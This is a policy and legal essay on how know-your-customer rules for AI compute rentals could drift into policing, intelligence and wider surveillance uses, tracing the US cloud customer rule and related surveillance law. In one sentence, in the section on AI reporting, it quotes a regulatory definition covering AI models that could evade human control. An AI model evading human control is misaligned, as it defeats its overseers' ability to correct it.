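# Function Creep in Customer Identification for AI Compute

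## Customer identification for cloud compute and the meaning of function creep

Customer identification for AI compute is a proposed duty on companies that rent out compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Before renting a customer a large number of chips, a company would have to establish who the customer is, check this against official records and keep the result. The duty comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer", or KYC, and the written procedure for carrying it out is called a customer identification program. Its supporters want it for compute because only a few firms can supply the computing power that the most capable AI models need, which makes those firms a convenient place to find out who is building what.

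A register of customers can remain in use after the reason for creating it has gone. Police, tax offices, trade negotiators and security services might find uses for a verified list of who rents the most powerful computers, even if nobody mentioned those uses when arguing for it. This is usually called function creep, the expansion of a data system beyond its accepted function without being noticed or properly decided on. How likely it is for compute depends first on what the register would hold and what its designers want it to do.

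### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips, called AI accelerators, linked together in a data center. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of these chips at once. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that building such a facility costs so much up front that many developers rent instead. They usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and networking over the internet and decides what to run on them. Someone who only uses a finished chatbot is buying a different service and has no direct access to the servers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are among the large IaaS providers. Some AI companies own their data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a provider, which blurs the line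 between provider and customer, and Heim and colleagues want any oversight scheme to cover in-house use as well.

Providers bill by the chip-hour, one chip for one hour, and a little arithmetic turns the bill into a measure of computation:

total operations ≤ number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second could perform at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. The actual number will be lower because chips sit idle some of the time, but the provider can calculate this maximum from the invoice alone. This makes a compute threshold workable as law. The legislator names an amount of computing power, and the duty to identify or report begins at that amount.

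From conversations with providers and the privacy policies of large and small firms, Heim and colleagues drew up an inventory of what providers hold.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, access times, device identifiers | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
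| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Individual machine | How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload | Code, training data, model settings | Normally no | Does not arise |

Account data may include more than the table suggests, such as government identity documents, tax identifiers and cookies that show which websites a user visited earlier. Providers already share some of their records with other companies for fraud prevention, with marketing vendors, and with governments that make an enforceable request.

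Customers care most about the bottom row, and providers deliberately build their services so that they cannot see it. But a provider that truthfully promises not to read a customer's code can still get a fair idea of what the customer is doing from the middle rows. A very large training run in 2024 had a recognizable signature: tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on a dataset from an MIT computing cluster, that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. They caution that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate could be far too high if each error means a false report to a regulator. They also concede that some of this metadata could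 reveal details of the customer's data.

### The Egan and Heim proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) made the clearest case for adding KYC to these records in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from a gap in US export controls: the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet a Chinese company could rent the same chips from an American cloud provider, which had no obligation to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on such rentals because a provider can cut off rented access at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They favored monitoring the rentals and intervening selectively. For public safety, they also wanted early warning of models that might help someone build a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks, wherever the developer came from.

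The scheme would apply only above a proposed threshold near the computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the most capable models. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, and a threshold at that level would have covered a handful of models. Providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the identity check.

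A fixed threshold that covers a handful of models in one year will soon cover more. Egan and Heim expected training runs to keep doubling in size every six to twelve months, bringing more developers under the scheme. If that pace held for three years, a threshold that began at the frontier would be between an eighth and a sixty-fourth of the size of frontier runs. They recommended regular review for this reason. A review could justify raising the threshold if society learned to cope with the risks, or lowering it if more efficient training methods let smaller runs produce equally worrying models.

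For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors, senior managers, board members and tax number. It would identify key personnel and every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would collect each person's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The provider would also record in general terms what the customer wanted the computing power for, look into anyone the customer sublet it to, and monitor whether usage matched the stated purpose.

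Some customers would be reported to the government as "high-risk". Part of the test for high risk is mechanical, such as checking names against existing US sanctions and export-control lists. Other factors require judgment: a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern", large flows of data to or from such a country, unclear funding, or a request for much more compute than the leading models at the time need. The government would write the high-risk profile and could later change it.

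Egan and Heim maintain that none of this requires the provider to look at a customer's code or data. That is true of their design, because chip-hours and hardware type come from the order and the bill. But this protects the customer's workload, while the register mostly contains information about people and companies. Heim and colleagues respond to the privacy worry by noting that the customers are a small number of large corporations, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals much more strictly than firms. That response works for chip-hours but is less convincing for the home address and birthplace of everyone who owns a quarter of an AI company. They also acknowledge that new reporting duties need weighing against "the potential for misuse or government overreach".

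Egan and Heim call the scheme a "flexible foundation" for oversight and name several things that governments could later build on it. Export authorities could use it to deny large amounts of compute to blacklisted companies. If Congress made the AI industry's voluntary safety commitments compulsory, providers could check for compliance before granting access. The scheme might also extend to hardware suppliers and to technology companies that use their own chips. Egan and Heim suggest combining it with a lighter identity check on all cloud customers, an idea already present in a 2021 executive order on cybercrime. They write that oversight of the computing power used to run models, as opposed to training them, "might also be a future policy tool". They also see the scheme as a source of leverage for promoting American AI standards abroad.

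By 2024 the list of proposed uses had grown. Heim and colleagues discuss extending checks to domestic customers, at a time when the US Commerce Department had just proposed a rule for foreign ones. They envisage providers refusing to run unlicensed models, and they suggest that usage records could inform policy on access to compute and on the environmental cost of data centers. These proposals were argued for in public, so it would be unfair to call them stealthy. But anyone judging a KYC scheme for compute should consider the uses that may be built on it as well as the initial identity checks.

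### What makes an expansion "creep"

People who write about surveillance often use the term "function creep" but seldom define it. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, a study of police DNA databases, use it to mean changes in how a technology is used, especially added uses. The Dutch paper *Function creep and privacy* includes the linking of systems, where data that an agency gathered for one function becomes connected to a system with a different function. Both definitions are easy to apply, but they cover harmless changes, such as a library starting to use its membership list to send reminders, as well as troubling ones.

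In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. To explain what is wrong with function creep, Koops defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, a system must have a proper activity, some understanding of what it is for. The change must transform that activity, not just enlarge it. People must also fail to notice the transformation as it happens, typically because each step looks like a small continuation of the last. This makes the change contestable, because a debate that should have taken place did not. On this account, people who call a development "function creep" are partly making an argument. They are claiming that an apparently smooth development has crossed a line, and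 demanding the missing debate.

Kornweitz rejects the whole approach in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. He takes Koops to represent the "standard view" that creep is an exception in a system that otherwise does its job, and argues instead that reuse is how such systems normally work. Developers build face recognition and similar tools so that customers can repurpose them, and calling each new use an aberration implies more control than anyone has. His main example is the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, a data company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying information to the Americans and retaliate. The Programme said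 that Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the danger to the workers came from what the government might imagine was being done with it.

Kornweitz's argument is a good objection to complacency, and the Syrian example applies to compute too. A foreign company might avoid an American cloud because of what the US government could do with the register, even if the government never did it. But the argument goes too far as a general theory. If every data system is always creeping, the term no longer distinguishes a register that stayed within its purpose for thirty years from one that the police had taken over by the second year, and anyone deciding whether to build a register needs to know about that difference. Kornweitz is also writing mainly about algorithmic tools such as image classifiers, whose flexibility is a selling point. A list of names and chip-hours is simpler, and it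 is flexible only because identity is useful to almost everybody.

### Who does the creeping

Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) argue in *Reassembling surveillance creep* that data systems spread only when particular people take them up and use them. They credit Dahl and Sætnan with a related explanation, in which creative users find new applications for a flexible technology and moral norms shift once the technology is in place. Bøge and Lauritsen's own evidence is the history of the Danish police DNA database, which can be followed in some detail because its dates are clear.

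Denmark set up its DNA database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate, and the law did not permit the police to register burglars. That autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, who had a burglary problem, noticed that a new laboratory technique could extract DNA from the saliva on a cigarette butt. They also noticed that the law restricted which identified people could go into the database but allowed unidentified traces from any crime scene. So they collected butts and soft-drink bottles from burgled houses, stored the profiles as unidentified, and compared them with blood samples from burglary suspects. Early in 2001 one suspect matched four stored traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and the Copenhagen police used it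 to connect cannabis dealers with abandoned stalls. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all other entries in the database combined. In 2005 the Danish parliament voted to let the police register burglars, dealers and most other people facing charges that carried prison sentences.

The events before 2005 are quiet drift. A local force found a use that the law had neither foreseen nor forbidden, and a success reported in the newspapers made that use normal. The 2005 vote is openly enacted expansion, because elected politicians changed the law in public and voters could hold them to account. But the practice had become routine over the previous four years, so parliament was deciding whether to stop something that worked, and its vote ratified a drift that nobody had decided on.

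The later functions that Egan and Heim list were intended from the outset. They fit Koops's definition of function creep badly, since anyone who has read the proposal can perceive them. But few people read proposals. If advocates plan a use and the eventual law does not mention it, the public has accepted only what the law says, and adding the use later still needs a separate decision.

The rest of the Danish story suggests that such systems can be slow to spread. In 2005 seven European countries agreed at Prüm, in Germany, to let their police search one another's DNA databases automatically. The network was due by August 2011, but five years later it was only partly working and Denmark had still not fully connected. Some countries had no database, governments struggled to find parliamentary majorities, national profiles recorded different parts of the genome, and home-grown software was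 incompatible across borders. Incompatibility was an unintended safeguard. A compute register might have less of that protection. Heim and colleagues call for providers to standardize and aggregate their reports, sensibly, because a developer could otherwise escape notice by splitting a training run among several clouds, but uniform records would also be much easier to pass to someone else.

### Four kinds of expansion

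A system can take on new purposes, share data with new recipients, cover more people or collect more kinds of data. Each of these changes can happen without the others. Suppose, for example, that a country requires cloud companies to verify every customer who rents enough chips for a training run above a certain size. The companies record each customer's name, owners and chip-hours, and a government safety office may consult the records after a serious accident with an AI model.

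A few years later, the safety office starts using the same records to decide which companies should receive research grants. Only the purpose has changed. Then the police gain access, becoming a new recipient. They serve the original purpose if they use the records to investigate an AI accident, but a new one if they use them to investigate tax fraud.

Meanwhile parliament openly votes to lower the threshold, which extends the registration requirement to university laboratories. Parliament could also have left the threshold alone until cheaper chips brought the same laboratories over it, without anyone having voted to include them. Finally, the companies begin to collect new data by recording what each customer says it is training and which employees log in. If the original law had provided for this in the third year, it would be an intended use of the system, open to criticism on its merits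 but hardly creep.

Some of these changes are easier for outsiders to spot than others. Customers notice when they are asked for new data, and a university notices when it has to start registering. But when an office that already holds the records starts using them for another purpose, the customer sees no new form and the cloud company receives no new request.

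## The US cloud customer rule, from cybercrime to AI reporting

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that is the closest the United States has come to general customer identification for compute. Most of the rule has nothing to do with AI. It grew out of an order that President Trump signed three years earlier to help investigators catch foreign hackers, and the reports on AI training were added late. The rule's purpose thus expanded from law enforcement to AI oversight, the reverse of the usual worry that a customer register built for safety will end up with the police.

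### An order against hackers who rent servers

Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. He said in the order that foreign hackers were renting American servers, then destroying the evidence and moving to other servers before officials could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and rent it to their own customers, made the hackers even harder to trace. Trump therefore gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them.

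He gave two reasons: to deter foreign hackers from using the servers, and to help investigate their transactions. O'Brien (2021), the national security adviser, likewise said the order would help investigators and network defenders. He also claimed, without offering evidence, that abuse of rented American servers had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the break-ins at the security company FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds. Neither document mentions AI.

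The order is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign persons after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In April 2015, President Obama had declared such an emergency over cyberattacks. The rule concerns foreign customers because of this legal basis, which also later affected how the government worded the AI provisions.

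Within two days, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track users of internet services. President Biden soon reversed many of Trump's last-minute orders but kept this one after several large attacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021).

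### The 2021 notice and its 21 comments

The Commerce Department missed the 180-day deadline. On September 24, 2021, it published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, an advance notice, which agencies use to ask the public questions before drafting a rule. In the notice, officials wrote that better records and identity checks would "better assist investigative efforts".

Some of their questions went beyond a basic identity check. They asked whether providers held other information that would help investigators, such as account logs or reports of abnormal activity, and what including it would cost. They also asked whether providers should have to report suspicious accounts without waiting for a request.

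The department received 21 comments. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, summarized them in its later proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Many commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of cloud services, and commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers. Others expected the rule to fail because competent hackers know how to get past an identity check. Most thought compliance would be a burden. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2021), a technology think tank, called both the identity checks and the power to restrict foreign customers "particularly problematic".

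Many commenters also asked the department to use the cloud customer rule to help American police get data from domain-name registries and registrars, the companies that manage and sell web addresses. This had little to do with renting servers. Registrars used to publish their customers' names and contact details in a directory that anyone could search. They stopped publishing most of this when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and police have found the data harder to obtain since then.

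The bureau left out domain registration, explaining that a registrar does not provide its customer with processing, storage or any other basic computing resource. Registration therefore fell outside the definition of an IaaS product in Trump's order, though a broader definition would have included it. The same definition covered proxy services, content delivery networks and the services that translate web addresses into the numbers computers use. The bureau was deciding what counts as cloud computing, and it did not say that police access to domain records would be an improper use of the rule.

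The request is an early example of how pressure for new uses can arise. No draft of the rule existed yet, and no official had proposed the extra use. The commenters who wanted it already had an unrelated problem that the rule might solve.

### How AI reporting entered the rule

Progress was then slow. In early 2023 the Biden administration told agencies in its National Cybersecurity Strategy to carry out Trump's order (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*). On August 16, 2023, the Commerce Department sent a draft rule to the White House for review.

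Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30. Section 4.2(c) required the department to make IaaS providers report any foreign person who rents their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report had to at least identify the person and disclose the training run. Section 4.2(d) required the department to make providers ensure that their foreign resellers verify customers too.

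The White House finished its review of the draft on January 19, 2024, and the department published a proposal implementing both orders ten days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2024), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The blog also reproduced the government's autumn 2023 regulatory agenda, which described the coming rule as implementing only the 2021 order. The August draft predated the order Biden signed in October, so officials must have added the AI provisions during the review.

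Officials attached these provisions to the existing cyber emergency by describing the models in terms of hacking. The rule covers large AI models that might be able to help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Part of the definition relies on the term "dual-use foundation model", which covers models that could help people make biological weapons or that could evade human control. The list of harmful uses also includes generating disinformation. Officials used an emergency about hacking to find out who was building powerful AI, and the wording made the new duty look like a small extension of the old one.

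### Who would have to identify whom

Suppose a software company in Brazil wants to rent servers from an American provider. The proposed rule, reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, would require the provider to first establish whether the company and all its beneficial owners are American. Beneficial owners are defined as in Egan and Heim's scheme.

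Because the customer is foreign, the provider would collect its name, address, country of incorporation, owners, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the places from which it will use the servers. The provider would also record the IP address, date and time whenever someone accesses or administers the account. Before opening the account, it would have to check documents or other evidence until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. Its written customer identification program would set out when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account if it could not verify the customer's identity.

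This duty has no compute threshold. The Commerce Department's version covers every foreign customer, including people on free trials, whereas Egan and Heim wanted detailed checks on the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. A student abroad who tries a small server would go through the same kind of check as a laboratory that rents ten thousand chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would have to check their customers' identities. It reached the higher figure by adding 1,812 US telecommunications resellers to its 25 core providers, although it thought most of those resellers probably do not sell cloud services. American resellers count as providers under the rule, but the foreign subsidiaries of American companies do not.

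Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and the text sets no maximum. The bureau justified the two-year minimum by saying that law enforcement might want the records if it suspected that an account had hosted an attack.

The rule would also make providers protect the records from third parties and from employees who have no need to see them. But the ban on sharing has an exception for any access that is "otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful", which would include access under a subpoena. One purpose of the records, given at the start of the proposed text, is "to facilitate law enforcement requests", so police who used them in a hacking investigation would be using them as intended.

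### Resellers and annual reports to the government

The Brazilian company might instead rent from a Portuguese reseller of American servers. The reseller would then have to run the same checks, and the American provider would have to make sure it did. If the Commerce Department asked for the reseller's written program, the provider would have ten days to produce it. A provider that knew of failings the reseller had not fixed would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would extend an American identity requirement to foreign companies dealing with foreign customers.

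Each provider would certify its program to the department every year. According to the text in AGORA, the certification would describe how the provider verifies customers and how it detects attacks and large AI training runs. It would also give the number of customers and the countries they are in, list foreign resellers, and give details of any foreign accounts the provider had failed to verify. The department could then assess compliance or request an audit.

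The annual certification does not include a list of customers. For ordinary accounts, the companies would keep the names and addresses, and an investigator would have to ask the right company for them. This offers modest protection by making it harder to search all customers at once.

### Exemptions

A provider could gain an exemption from the identification duty by setting up an approved program to deter abuse of its servers. Under the program, the provider would look for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by, for example, monitoring the customer or notifying the police. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each exemption after consulting the defense secretary, the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence.

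In deciding whether to exempt a provider, the secretary would consider how far it voluntarily helps law enforcement by supplying forensic information for investigations, and whether it takes part in an industry consortium that shares data using privacy-protecting methods. So a company that did not want to collect its customers' identities would have a reason to watch their behavior more closely and cooperate more with law enforcement. The government could revoke the exemption at any time, and an exempt provider would still have to report AI training.

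### Cutting off a person or a country

The rule would give the secretary two "special measures". Under the first, the secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for attacks or supplying them to attackers. Under the second, the secretary could do the same to everyone located in a foreign country, if the secretary found that a "significant number" of people there (the text gives no figure) were using or supplying the servers in this way.

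When judging a country, the secretary would consider whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States and how successfully American officials have obtained information from it. A government's reluctance to help American police could therefore contribute to its citizens losing access to American cloud services, including citizens who had done nothing wrong.

The special measures would have some limits. To impose one, the secretary would have to consult six other senior officials, publish a written determination and consider the harm to legitimate business. Providers would not have to act for 180 days. The secretary would notify two congressional committees within ten days, and each measure would lapse after 365 days unless the secretary published an extension. The duties to identify customers and report AI training have no expiry date.

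### The AI training report

Unlike in the rest of the scheme, the customer's identity in an AI report goes straight to the government. According to the text in AGORA, a provider would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider, which would pass the report on. If an American company invested in a foreign AI startup and paid partly in cloud credits, it would have to report the deal once it had reason to believe that the startup would use the credits to train a covered model.

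The report would include the customer's identity, owners, address, payment details and IP addresses. It would also give the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and type of chips. It would describe how the trained model is protected from theft and list any security incidents in the previous four years that had let someone access the model without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then ask for more information about any activities or risks that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have another 15 days to reply.

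A provider would have to report a covered transaction when it had "knowledge" of it. The rule uses the definition of knowledge from export control law, which includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding finding out. The rule does not require providers to read customers' code, but they would have to describe each year how they detect large training runs, and they could be liable for ignoring the signs. That would push them towards monitoring power use and network traffic, which Heim and colleagues showed can reveal what a customer is doing.

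A violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Penalties this severe would give providers good reason to report when in doubt.

### Industry's objections in 2024

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which represents companies that build and run the internet's infrastructure, argued in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that a provider should be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI models. A provider that could accept a signed statement would have much less reason to monitor the customer's machines. This would intrude less on customers and save the coalition's members money, but it would also catch less, because a customer with something to hide could lie.

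ITIF objected again, more broadly, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It agreed that the government should stop foreign hackers from exploiting American cloud services but argued that the proposed solutions had several deficiencies and would not work. If that is right, the loss of privacy is much harder to justify, because the system would collect honest customers' identities while the hackers evaded it.

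An agency normally answers the main comments on a proposal when it issues the final rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the 2021 comments in its 2024 proposal, but it has not yet responded to the objections raised in 2024.

### What survived the repeal

Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's AI order (Order 14110) the same day, but left his own 2021 order (Order 13984) in place. In March 2026 he extended the cyber emergency for another year. His notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), still lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks Order 14110 as revoked.

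The repeal removed the instruction behind the AI training report. The Commerce Department could try to revive the report under Trump's 2021 order, which lets it take whatever actions are necessary to carry out the order's purposes. But it would have to argue that tracking AI training is necessary to stop foreign hackers, and the order never mentions AI. The customer checks have a much stronger legal basis. Even the requirement to identify customers who buy through resellers has some support in the 2021 order, which covers people who sublet servers as well as those who rent them directly.

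The proposal appears to be still pending. AGORA listed it as proposed but not enacted in March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated index of federal rules, showed no matching final rule in February 2026. Neither is an official statement, and agencies sometimes let a proposal sit for years without withdrawing it. Meanwhile, the department has pursued a related aim through export controls. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power that has its own "know your customer" component.

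The scheme still has a legal basis for its policing purpose, but no longer for its AI purpose. People who supported the scheme as a way to oversee dangerous AI could end up with a system that identifies cloud customers mainly to investigate hackers.

### Expansion before the rule took effect

The case shows how the system's design grew over three years. There is no record of officials misusing the system, because no provider has yet had to comply with it.

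AI oversight is the clearest new purpose, but it fits Koops's idea of function creep only in part, because Biden announced it in a public order and the department gave people three months to comment. Still, the wording about cyberattacks made the change look smaller than it was. The department's description of the rule's purpose had also become looser by then. Trump's order had defined malicious cyber activity as attacks on computers, networks and the information in them. In its announcement of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed fraud, theft and the facilitation of terrorism among the risks. Many frauds involve no such attack, but an official who wanted to use the records against ordinary fraud could quote the announcement.

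I think the change in recipients matters more than the change in purpose, because customers would have the hardest time seeing it. Under the 2021 order, providers would have held the records and investigators would have asked for them. The AI report would have given the Commerce Department its own file on foreign AI developers. The proposed text restricts what companies may share but does not similarly restrict the department, so only general laws on government records would limit where the file went next. Trump's order also states that nothing in it restricts authorized intelligence, military or law enforcement activities.

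The 2024 proposal would also cover more people. In 2021 the department asked whether checking foreigners would in practice mean checking everyone. Under the proposal it nearly would, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The remaining duties would not apply to Americans once the provider had established their status. But the proposal does not require providers to delete the information Americans had submitted to prove it, though the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether to require this.

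For AI training, the number of people covered would depend on technical conditions that the department planned to set and update through "interpretive rules", which an agency can usually issue without first inviting public comment. The department could therefore have lowered a compute threshold, and brought many smaller developers into the reporting system, just by publishing a notice in the Federal Register.

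The proposed rule required less data about customers' identities, but more about AI training, than the orders it implemented. The 2021 order called for providers to keep each foreign customer's national identification number. The bureau dropped this after public comment because verifying the numbers would be too burdensome and was unnecessary for establishing identity. For AI, Biden's order required reports to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of a training run. In the three months between that order and the proposal, officials added the size and dates of the run, the chips, the security practices and the four-year history of security incidents.

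## What the rule would add to records governments can already obtain

The proposed rule would require cloud companies to collect names, addresses, card numbers and login records. They already have much of this information, and American investigators can already demand it. Egan and Heim similarly write that monitoring usage records "does not require privacy trade-offs". On this view, customers lose little when the government requires companies to collect information they already collect in the course of business.

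The argument is partly right, and it is fairly easy to check in the United States because statutes set out which records the authorities can get and how. But comparing the fields alone doesn't show whether the details are true, how long the company keeps them, or whether anyone has to ask for them.

### Subpoenas, letters and data stored abroad

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how American authorities obtain records from companies that store or process data for the public, including companies that rent out servers. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703, an investigator with a subpoena can get a customer's subscriber records, which are the name, address, telephone number or other account identifier, network addresses, session times and lengths, type of service, and "means and source of payment". No judge has to approve the subpoena beforehand, and the government does not have to tell the customer.

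The government needs a court order to obtain more detailed records about the customer. To get the order, it must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. Investigators generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to obtain the files and messages a customer keeps on the servers.

The Commerce Department's list of fields closely follows the subpoena list and repeats the phrase "means and source of payment". The overlap makes sense because the rule is partly meant to help with law enforcement requests. Police already have the power to ask for these details, and the rule would make sure that the company had them.

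In terrorism and espionage investigations, the FBI can also use a national security letter, which a senior FBI official signs without a judge's approval. Under 18 U.S.C. 2709, the FBI can request a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. The FBI and internet companies have long disagreed about whether the statute also covers login records. The statute applies to communications companies, so a firm that only rents out servers might contest a letter. The FBI can forbid the company to tell the customer about the letter.

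The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over records in their "possession, custody, or control" even if they store them in another country. The act also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American companies, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. A customer record that a provider created for the Commerce Department could therefore reach the British police without the department's involvement.

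### Section 702 and the wider definition of a provider

Intelligence agencies have a separate power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets them surveil foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants and compel American companies to help, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence must first submit a certification, which lasts up to a year, and a special court must approve it. Agencies use the power to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public (2026).

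Under section 702, the court has approved collection on terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. Training a large AI model does not by itself make a foreign company a target, though a state-backed laboratory might qualify under the foreign governments category. The agencies would mainly seek the target's communications. They might learn about a training run from engineers' emails, but section 702 does not give them a general list of who is renting chips.

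Congress widened the definition of a service provider in 2024. The old definition included telephone companies, email services and businesses offering remote storage or processing, so it covered the large cloud companies. The new wording added other service providers with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. Congress exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

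The government wanted the change because the surveillance court had ruled that one unnamed company fell outside the old definition. Charlie Savage reported in the New York Times in April 2024 that the company ran a data center for cloud computing. Congress's wording goes well beyond data centers and could cover a landlord who owns the building, a contractor who repairs the machines, or a reseller with access to them. CyberScoop reports that critics warned it could dramatically expand surveillance. The Justice Department promised Congress that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but the statute contains no such limit.

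Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but companies must still obey directives under the court's existing authorizations, which run until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The newsletter also reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. The future of the wider definition depends on Congress. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, the privacy group EPIC calls for a revision.

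Section 702 has also acquired a use quite different from its original one. Before it lapsed, it allowed officials to search the collected messages when vetting foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. If agencies had collected a foreign engineer's emails for intelligence purposes, officials could have searched them when the engineer applied for a visa.

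### Why the Constitution protects files better than account details

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant. But under the third-party doctrine, people can lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone customer dialed.

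The bank in *Miller* kept the records because a federal law required it to, and the Court did not think this made a difference. A cloud customer therefore probably would not win by arguing that the provider asked for identification only because the Commerce Department required it to.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile phone company. It reasoned that these records reveal far more about a person than deposit slips do. It also doubted that people share them voluntarily, since it is hard to take part in modern society without a phone.

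The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the bank. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, and that users had chosen to turn on the location service. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It compared the location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

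*The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but cover less and less of modern technology. Justice Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning might eventually protect a person's Amazon purchases. Some courts are much more cautious. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their unprotected Google searches. The lawyer Fallon cites that ruling as a sign of how aggressively courts still apply the doctrine.

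A cloud customer's code and training data resemble the documents in *Chatrie*. The name, address and card number in the account file resemble the deposit slips in *Miller*, because the company keeps them for its own business and the customer rarely looks at them. A developer could argue, as in *Carpenter*, that nobody can build a leading AI model without renting chips, but few people need ten thousand chips to take part in modern society. So *Chatrie* gives more protection to the customer's files, which the proposed rule does not cover, than to the identity records the rule would require.

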